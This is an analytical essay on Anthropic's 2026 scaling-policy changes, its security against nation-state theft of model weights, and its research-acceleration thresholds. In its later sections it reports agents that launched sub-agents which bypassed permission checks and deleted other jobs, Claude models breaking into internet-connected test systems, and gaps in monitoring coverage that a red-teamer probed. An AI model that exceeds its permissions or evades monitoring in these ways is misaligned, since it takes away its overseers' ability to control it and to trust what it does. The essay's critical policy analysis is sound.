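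The grey zone is a real problem, and the ASL-3 episode is good evidence for it. But the rest of the argument is stronger when applied to careless companies than to thieves. If a government can copy each new model soon after Anthropic trains it, Anthropic's lead over that government lasts only until the next theft, and each advance gives the government a better model to steal. The government still needs chips, so the lead isn't worthless. But a developer that stays ahead to keep AI out of careless hands also has to protect its weights from theft.

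The argument also assumes that Anthropic is among the careful developers. Its competitors could say the same of themselves, and if they all did, none of them would pause. Karnofsky replies that in the present race, at least some companies would continue even if the others stopped.

### Whether the security is out of reach

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance in February 2026 that a model would cross the old ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. As evidence, he quotes RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was out of reach.

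That quotation supports a claim about SL5, but Anthropic recommends SL4, which a company already at SL3 might reach in two to three years. If Anthropic was at SL3 and started in earnest in February 2026, it might reach SL4 between early 2028 and early 2029. That could still be too late, so Karnofsky may well be right about the deadline. But a company that expects to be a year late can do a lot to reduce the delay, and it would have no reason to try if it thought the task was impossible.

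Anthropic was also partly responsible for the deadline. In 2023 it had called for years of planning, and work that began then would have been far along by 2026. Karnofsky writes that even in 2023 he thought security against state attackers would be unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he wanted companies to agree that such security was desirable, start working towards it and "figure something out" if time ran short. He had not expected people to treat the policy as a hard promise by one company.

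### Arguments in place of lists

Anthropic dropped AI Safety Levels for future models because it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid". It still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections. For later models, it prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

There is a good case for this approach in security, because a company required to install a listed product may neglect a better one. Karnofsky compares the approach to drug regulation, where a company has to address certain topics but chooses how to show that its product is safe.

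However, the complaint is an odd reason for dropping ASL-4, because Anthropic had only promised to write a list for ASL-4 and never had one. Also, nobody outside Anthropic can reject its argument, whereas a drug regulator can reject a drug. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough. He asks whether readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own case would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to judge theirs.

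Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that it would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether they succeed. Until such bodies exist, a fixed test would leave developers less room to argue that they had passed than a written case would. For example, a developer could hire an independent team to try to steal the weights using a state's routine methods, and publish whether the team succeeded, without needing a list of controls.

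### What the old pledge did inside the company

Karnofsky also credits the old policy with real progress on ASL-3. Many departments had to cooperate to make the models harder to jailbreak, and he believes they would not have done so without a public goal.

Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against all sorts of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought that even skilled technical staff with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought that such insiders were out of scope. This makes it more plausible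 that the May 2025 footnote excluding those insiders settled a real disagreement, although in favour of the easier standard.

Preparation for ASL-4 went worse. The goals felt "daunting and abstract", and the company could either try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve its security gradually and hope not to need ASL-4 soon. Everyone knew that declaring a model over the threshold could force a very damaging pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

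This testimony is valuable because it comes from someone with strong reason to present the company well. It shows that a clause with severe consequences can bias the judgment meant to trigger it. A commenter, aysja, drew a harsher conclusion, which Mowshowitz repeats, that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure its models when the answer might hurt the company, the experiment in self-government has failed.

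Anthropic had other options besides removing the consequence. It could have let outsiders, rather than the people under pressure, decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. But Karnofsky explains that few suitable reviewers exist, since they need expertise, access to secrets and no ties to the company. To make the goal less abstract, Anthropic could more simply have given its engineers a dated list of SL4 measures, which they might have found less daunting.

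### When Anthropic must still wait

Appendix A, the new consequence clause, makes Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. In it, "highly capable" models are those that cross the research threshold. The first three rows below are Anthropic's, and the last covers a case Anthropic left out.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its recommendations | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
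| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weak protections | Nothing specific | No |

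Mowshowitz thinks the omitted case is the most likely one, and presumes that Anthropic would proceed in that case. One careless competitor is enough to produce that case. For illustration, if Anthropic had four close rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Uncertainty also makes delay less likely, because Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Companies hide their unreleased models and the details of their security, so Anthropic will often have neither. Karnofsky agrees that such facts are very hard to know. He describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and says its benefits and drawbacks are fairly small.

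In the first case, something close to the old pledge still applies. If Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, it must either delay or make an argument along the lines of its recommendations, which include SL4. But a delay can last only as long as the lead. If Anthropic is six months ahead and SL4 still needs two years of work, it can resume with eighteen months of that work unfinished. The clause is therefore useful for finishing protections that are nearly ready. A successful theft could also end the duty if it gave a competitor an equally good model.

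The old clause began with a high standard, which Anthropic could lower if a competitor was careless. Williams and Freund point out that the new clause begins with a lower standard, which Anthropic has to raise only if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. The two clauses might lead to the same decision when the facts are clear, but when they aren't, Anthropic now has to meet only the lower standard instead of the higher one.

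### Approval by the board and the Trust

Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, which is called marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and only inform the board and the Trust.

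Anthropic must then also explain in the report how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how the public benefits from its decision to continue, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total risk is small. For weight security, it would have to write something like "a state could probably steal this model, and we are continuing because it could steal a rival's too". The rule has some force because few companies would want to publish that.

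It also has gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are in the best position to influence the decision on whether the argument played a "major" role. The approval also applies to a report published every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish an updated analysis, but the policy sets no requirement that the model must meet before release. Mowshowitz considers this the most important omission and would require the board and the Trust to approve every substantial increase in capability. Williams and Freund suggest something similar for models above a set level.

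### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic did, and that it had benefited from the promise. Supporters cited it when recruiting people worried about AI and when answering critics. He quotes a comment by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that under the first policy "the security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own". Oliver Habryka, a critic who had questioned Anthropic employees about the policy for years, recalls them saying that they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. Hubinger replies that he described where the policy's lines were but never said that Anthropic would not move them.

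Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have kept a bad rule just because it had promised to, and he credits it for announcing the change before it needed it. But he argues that voluntary promises work only because people get angry when a company breaks them, so anyone who wants such promises to work must be angry even when the company had good reasons. He also notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep itself able to pause, and he fears that without that preparation it may not seriously consider a pause even when one would be wise.

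Karnofsky replies that critics should ask whether the new policy is better. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the old one, which included an escape clause, though he accepts that the company gave the impression of a firmer commitment and is responsible for that. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better aiming for a personal record than a world record. The change also signals to governments that companies cannot keep the risks low by themselves, which he thinks is true.

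The dates weaken his defence a little. Karnofsky began to push for the new approach in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls that staff could see early discussions of something like it in January. On 31 March, Anthropic published the version that tied ASL-4 to two thresholds. Outsiders who read about these triggers for state-level security could not have known that some employees were already discussing whether to give up the scheme. This doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders had decided anything, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release.

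Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, but it would have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They remain concerned that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reporting, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

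Anthropic had a fourth option, at least for security. It could have dropped the promise to pause and still committed to building SL4 by a stated year, whatever its competitors did. The collective-action argument applies mainly to pausing, and is much weaker against spending money on buildings, chips and vetting while the company continues to train models. Williams and Freund propose something similar, with minimum staffing or investment for safety goals. Karnofsky would answer that security against states slows research so much that it resembles a pause, but most of that slowdown begins only when the strict rules come into force.

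### The later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, adds a note that Appendix A does not prevent a pause in other circumstances. Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. The company described this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had forbidden a pause. The note does not require Anthropic to pause, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that its policy obliged it to continue. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

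Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves the SL4 recommendation, the proviso and the company's own plans as they were in February. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

By then Anthropic had used its freedom to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and in early December it was too soon to tell whether this pause would qualify. Holding back a release does little to protect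 a model from theft.

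## 2026: Anthropic's security work measured against its own deadlines

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to protect future models from state attackers, it replaced it with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security goals, most with target dates. Anthropic warns that the goals may change, but it promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken any of them because "we simply can't execute". It keeps a log of changes and an archive of old goals, so outsiders can see what happened to each deadline.

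For the public version, Anthropic removed passages that might reveal trade secrets or help attackers. All its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full text.

### The research deadline moves

The goal that dealt most directly with states was a set of research projects Anthropic calls "moonshot R&D". In the May version of the Roadmap, Anthropic said it might "at some point in the future" become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers, and that it wanted to explore ambitious defences. It may already be one. Constantin reports that the head of the intelligence firm Strider thinks spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries.

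By 2 April Anthropic had chosen and started two projects. One was a mock research environment with extreme security, which would show what it is like to develop AI on an isolated network. The other, then called provable inference, was a way to check which weights had produced a given output.

On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase by 138 days, from 15 May to 30 September. It judged that spending the resources on hardening its existing systems would do more for safety. For almost three months, the page also mistakenly listed 15 September as a deadline, until Anthropic corrected it in July.

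The choice was defensible. A state will usually take the easiest way in, and exploiting an unpatched server is easier than any attack a moonshot project might prevent. Karnofsky had also worried that Anthropic was neglecting small, dull improvements, which the hardening work was meant to cover. But outsiders could see only the decision's downside. Anthropic kept the hardening deadline at 1 July 2027, although it had moved resources to that work to speed it up, and it set no public milestones along the way.

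In the same entry, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. This casts serious doubt on SL5, which relies on full isolation, but matters less for SL4, which does not. Anthropic could therefore give up on full isolation and still build what its own policy recommends.

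The doubt also weakens the policy that Anthropic had replaced in February, which gave an isolated network as an example of a quick stopgap. That stopgap may have been feasible for a model that nobody needed to use, because locking away one model's weights is much easier than moving a company's research onto an isolated network. But Anthropic would want to use a model at the research threshold every day, so isolating it would probably not have been quick.

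### What the two prototypes do against theft

Anthropic published its results on 19 October and judged that it had broadly achieved both goals. For the first goal, it had built prototypes of its key workflows and infrastructure as they would look under extreme security, and studied which systems would take longest to change. It spent most of the effort running real workloads in these environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

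A prototype like this does not protect any weights by itself. If the company's best model is still stored on ordinary servers, a thief will target those servers. Even if the weights are moved to the isolated network, anyone who can walk in with a drive can copy them unless there are also guards, searches and locked racks.

The prototype gave Anthropic a way to measure how much security against states slows research. Much of the argument for dropping the old pledge rested on the claim that the slowdown would be severe enough to resemble a pause. Anthropic did not publish a figure in its October update. Any figure from the prototype would probably be too low, because a software prototype doesn't capture the time lost to physical controls, such as requiring engineers to leave their phones at the door and wait for a second person before touching a machine.

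Two by-products may matter sooner. Anthropic listed the controls it would need and has started to put them into production. It also plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running models in isolation is a narrower goal than doing research there, and it looks feasible because Anthropic already sells the US government a version of Claude that runs on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), users of that version need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. The most capable model behind it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the company's best. But isolating one copy of a model does not protect other copies of the same weights.

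Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, because people who believe a network is closed may stop checking whether it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment and left it connected to the internet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 141,006 instances of this unintended access before a retrospective review found it. The environment was unrelated to the research prototype and did not hold Anthropic's weights.

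The second prototype, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. A model's output depends on the question, the weights and random choices made while generating it. A checker that has all three can verify an output by running the model again and seeing whether the result matches.

This can help against one kind of theft, in which a hacker who controls a server running the model hides pieces of the weights in its answers to customers. A check can catch the altered answers because they differ from what the model would have written. At ChatGPT's 2024 volume, a thief who controlled every byte of the answers could steal a one-terabyte model in 80 days. If the check left room to hide data in only 1 per cent of the traffic, the theft would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years. Some room will probably remain, because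 the same model can give slightly different results on different chips.

The check is no use against a thief who copies the file directly, since that thief doesn't need the model to answer anything. Anthropic's stated aim is instead to make sure that nobody has tampered with its models' output. For the same reason, it now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models read and write. The signatures have already caught one rare and harmless glitch. They show whether text changed after a machine signed it, but a hacker who controls the machine can sign any text.

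Anthropic then removed the research goal from its list of current goals. As of 19 October, the hardening work was the only security goal still listed, so the plan to run models in isolation, probably the project's most useful result, has no deadline.

### "A strong majority" of an unpublished list

Anthropic's hardening goal, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of its list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027. It expects this to make its internal systems much harder to attack for anyone who wants to steal the weights or interfere with training.

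If Anthropic reports on 1 July 2027 that it has met this goal, outsiders will know only that the company believes it has. They won't know how many improvements were on the list, how many the company skipped, or whether the skipped ones were the hardest. Anthropic gives no figure for "strong majority", which could mean 65 per cent or 95.

A majority is also an odd target because Anthropic's reason for the goal is that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". Suppose the list has 40 items that each close one route, and Anthropic completes 30. An attacker who tries five of the 40 routes at random has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one open. Real defences come in layers, so one open route would rarely lead to the weights, and Anthropic presumably does the most important items first. But a state chooses its routes carefully and is likely to look for whatever a company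 finds too difficult or expensive to fix.

The list can change as well. In October Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines, which a customer rents without the cloud provider's layer of software. The additions are sensible, since a company that runs its own buildings takes over work that Amazon or Google did before, and strong physical security is much cheaper to design into a data centre than to add later. They could make the overall goal harder or easier to meet, depending on the new items, because a few easy ones would bring a strong majority closer.

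Employees can check more than outsiders because they have the full text. If Anthropic declared success after finishing half the list, hundreds of people might know, and some might object. This is a check on the company, but it depends on staff who own shares in it and may not want to embarrass it. Sharing the list so widely also creates a security risk, since Anthropic warns that states may pressure its employees.

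Anthropic could let outsiders check more without publishing the list. It could say how many items the list has and how many are finished. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and let an auditor confirm in July 2027 that the company had measured itself against the original list.

### Watching its own staff and agents

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic also wants to move towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This might protect against an employee recruited by a state better than either prototype would, because an insider with permission to use the weights doesn't have to break in.

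Anthropic's security work was still far from complete in August 2026, judging by ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's second Risk Report. Anthropic's monitors checked every output in some kinds of internal AI use, but 0.2 per cent or less in others. The system also had simple ways to switch monitoring off. A tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

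In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. The same gap in logging could have hidden a theft for much longer, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Anthropic has added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents, but its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

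These monitors mainly look for misbehaviour by AI models and may never detect a human who copies weights. Anthropic has separate security monitoring for that. The Roadmap goal is meant to bring the two together, but it only describes "moving toward" a state and sets no minimum that Anthropic must reach by January.

### Ten controls and the attackers they leave out

The Risk Reports are the best public evidence of current protection. In February, Anthropic described a programme that should protect the weights of its ASL-3 models from most non-state attackers, and listed ten notable controls. The table groups these controls and shows how a capable state might get past each group.

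| Controls | What they hinder | How a state might get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes quickly | Take the file slowly or by several routes |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | One stolen account or one dishonest employee | Recruit or deceive a second person; exploit the approval software |
| Only approved programs on staff devices | Ordinary malware | Use a zero-day in an approved program |
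| Hardware login keys, approved devices, hourly login for privileged accounts, approved network locations | Using stolen passwords from elsewhere | Take over an employee's own computer while they are logged in |
| Limits on where weights can be stored, separation between networks | Moving weights to an outside account; spreading from a weak system to a sensitive one | Exploit the cloud provider's software |
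| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Going unnoticed | Imitate an engineer's normal work |

Most ways around these protections require an unknown software flaw or an insider, and ASL-3 still doesn't cover attackers who can obtain either. In February, Anthropic wrote that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

The August report, published on the 14th, covers events up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is, its ten controls match February's one for one. The public list shows no sign of movement towards SL4, though Anthropic could have tightened a data limit or closed exceptions without adding a new kind of control. In February Anthropic marked a redaction on only one control. In August it withheld caveats on six, without showing which. The increase may reflect a more candid internal assessment or more exceptions, but outsiders cannot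 tell.

In August Anthropic also said that its admission about state attackers applies to every frontier developer. Faisal adds that the company says it is investing heavily in order to stop such attackers. The claim about other developers is plausible, but Anthropic has no inside knowledge of their security.

Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get worse. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. AI is increasing the capabilities of motivated attackers faster than defences mature. And as the company closes legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

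The last reason is that defences against distillation may make theft more attractive. Anthropic now has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that its newest public model writes between steps of a task, so that copiers learn less from it. If such defences work, a government that used to get much of what it wanted by buying answers has more reason to try to steal the model's weights, and Anthropic needs stronger security against theft.

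A company therefore has to keep improving its security to maintain the same level of protection. The ten controls that stopped criminals in February may stop fewer of them a year later if criminals can buy or borrow AI that finds new flaws. Anthropic acknowledges in the Roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

The reports can also cover only the problems Anthropic notices. In April 2026 contractors at its data-labelling suppliers used a software flaw to obtain a key to unreleased models, including one called Mythos Preview, and had access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not get any weights. The fast response is encouraging, but two weeks would be long enough to copy a terabyte at one megabyte a second. The systems that hold weights are monitored more closely than a supplier's platform,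 so Anthropic might well notice a theft of weights sooner.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that lasted much longer, in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log that might have revealed the fault. Anthropic assessed the risk in February without knowing this, and in August it downgraded its assessment of its own protections. The fault did not involve model weights, but it shows that a company can honestly report that a control is working and be wrong.

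An outside review might catch some of these mistakes. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. He also credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming things it could have kept private, and the report somewhat improved his opinion of the company.

### The Financial Times ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that outside security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. According to Faisal, the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

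Anthropic's objection is the main public evidence that RAND assigned the rating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with the standards, and says the rating applies to the companies, not their models. A company could protect its most dangerous model better than its overall rating implies, or leave a copy on a poorly protected system.

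Without internal access, an assessor can rate a company too low by missing controls it keeps secret, or too high by missing exceptions and bypasses. So the objection is a good reason to treat the exact level as uncertain, but not to conclude that the real level is higher.

Anthropic's own documents also support the rating. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, but ASL-3 excludes every insider who has access to the systems that process weights or can request it. A company would therefore have to do more than ASL-3 requires to meet SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has researched security at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the paper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

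The rating of OpenAI is harder to check, because OpenAI has not said which attackers its security should stop, so there is no admission to compare the rating with. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that a small Indian firm called Hacktron used Claude to break into the company in September. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), and such programmes exist so that friendly hackers find security holes first. Breaking into a company's network is also much easier than stealing its model weights. But a company at SL3 should be able to keep out a criminal syndicate, which has more people and money than Hacktron.

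*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, similarly put frontier companies at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart had guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If that guess and the December ratings are both about right, the two leading developers gained roughly one level in a year and a half, with the hardest part still ahead.

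Defending against even the routine operations of a leading state agency requires SL4, so a company at SL3 may not stop them. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) understated this remaining gap in *חשש בארה"ב*, which said that the companies can handle routine cyberattacks but not advanced espionage by states.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, sees a mismatch between how dangerous the companies say AI is and how much they spend on security. Mehta quotes her as saying they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems, control their supply chains and restrict employees' access, and accepts that this could slow their work. She also wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help.

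Neuberger's argument for a requirement is stronger on incentives. Anthropic has already postponed its isolation research once because other work seemed more urgent, and a company in a race will always have other urgent work. Rosen is right that a requirement alone would not be enough for the highest level, since a company can't defend against methods it has never heard of.

### What a date adds to a threshold

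Under the old pledge, Anthropic did not have to finish any ASL-4 security until it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky has described the strong pressure to avoid declaring this. The Roadmap's end-of-September deadline applied regardless of what Anthropic's models could do, and in October the company had to describe what it had built. Anthropic never published an ASL-4 standard in the 29 months between its first policy and the change of February 2026. In eight months under the Roadmap, it disclosed a delay and the reason for it, its doubts about isolation, two prototypes, and the absence of physical controls in one of them.

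Some of this success comes from setting easier goals, since building a prototype is far less work than securing a company. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met each goal. Of the seven goals on the May list, it counted three as met by 19 October and retired one, on alignment, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals work best. The other three, including the hardening work and the monitoring of insiders, were still to come. Anthropic had also decided in May not to replace an earlier goal on data retention, because it thought other internal processes would be enough to get the work done.

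The security goals measure work, such as projects begun, prototypes built and items finished, but none specifies an attacker that Anthropic should be able to stop. Anthropic could meet every goal on time and remain at SL3, and the public would have no result showing that its security had fallen short. A goal could include both a date and an attacker. For example, by the end of 2028, an independent team using a state's routine methods should be unable to steal a test file guarded like the weights. The Roadmap contains no such goal and sets no date for SL4, the level that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry.

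Missing a date also has no effect on what Anthropic may train or use. The old policy at least made training and use depend on security, though it was doubtful that a pause would happen in practice. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The hardening goal is due in July 2027, and if it slips by as much as the moonshot research did, it will move to 16 November.

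## 2025 to December 2026: models approach the thresholds before the security is ready

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, the point at which it recommends that every developer protect its models at roughly SL4. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from an amended filing for the company's stock-market listing. Anthropic based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on the models it already had. Less than four weeks later, the Financial Times reported ratings that put the company's security at or just below SL3.

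Until then, Anthropic had maintained all year that its models fell short of its research thresholds, but it had grown less and less sure.

### From Opus 4.6 to Model 2

The first doubts were about a lower threshold, AI R&D-4. Under the policy in force until February 2026, a model reached it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had made a similar comment about the previous model, Opus 4.5.

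Anthropic responded sensibly to the doubt about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold by writing the kind of safety case that crossing it would have required. The resulting *Sabotage Risk Report* rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model as very low but not negligible. It leaves out threats in which people play the central part, so it does not assess what a thief might do with the model.

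This precaution took fairly little effort, because the threshold called for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. A company can't take the same precaution at a threshold that calls for SL4 if it hasn't built that security. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped AI R&D-4.

In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February evidence about the higher threshold did not adequately support the company's conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answers, and measures that would show a speed-up sooner.

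By then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, Anthropic found in April that the model had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research rather than AI, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's research moves twice as fast, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and work out what the results mean. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project and AI makes it five times faster, the whole project finishes about 1.5 times as fast.

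Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. Mowshowitz gives the scores from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview diagnosed 54.8 per cent of them, the later Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3 per cent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Model 2 closed about a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview's score and that mark.

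These scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so the scores understate how many of the company's everyday problems the models can diagnose. The dip for Mythos 5 also suggests that the test does not closely track general ability. But Anthropic had few better tests left. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's admission that its most concrete task tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Researchers call such tests saturated, because models already score near the top and a better model can't score much higher.

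Anthropic relied more on its estimate of the overall pace. It reported in August that AI had sped up its progress "by less than a factor of 2", the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

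The difference between a factor of 1.97 and a factor of 2 is too small to settle whether the models had crossed the threshold, because nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so doubling the pace would multiply it by 9², or 81, while a factor of 1.97 would multiply it by about 76. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

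Readers cannot easily check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it describes the kinds of evidence that are missing.

### What the November declaration sets in motion

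On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The threshold can therefore come into force before any model has crossed it.

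Counting expected acceleration improves security, because a company that waits for proof will start building its defenses far too late. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so the warning could be anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year.

Anthropic has finished or nearly finished much of the work it planned for this threshold. It considers its experimental security projects broadly successful, and central monitoring of AI development is due on 1 January 2027. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October, it reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, usually in a day or two instead of weeks or months. This is impressive, but better protection against jailbreaks does not stop someone who copies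 the weights.

Anthropic could therefore carry out nearly everything it planned for the threshold and still have weights that a state could steal.

The declaration creates one useful test, because Anthropic has promised to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. Anthropic should then have to say plainly whether its security is close to SL4.

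### A better definition or a moving line?

Anthropic reworded the thresholds three times in the months before the declaration.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold only if it can stand in for the rare experts whom such a project needs |
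| 3.4, July 2026 | AI progress must actually speed up; it is not enough that AI makes up for a slowdown from other causes |

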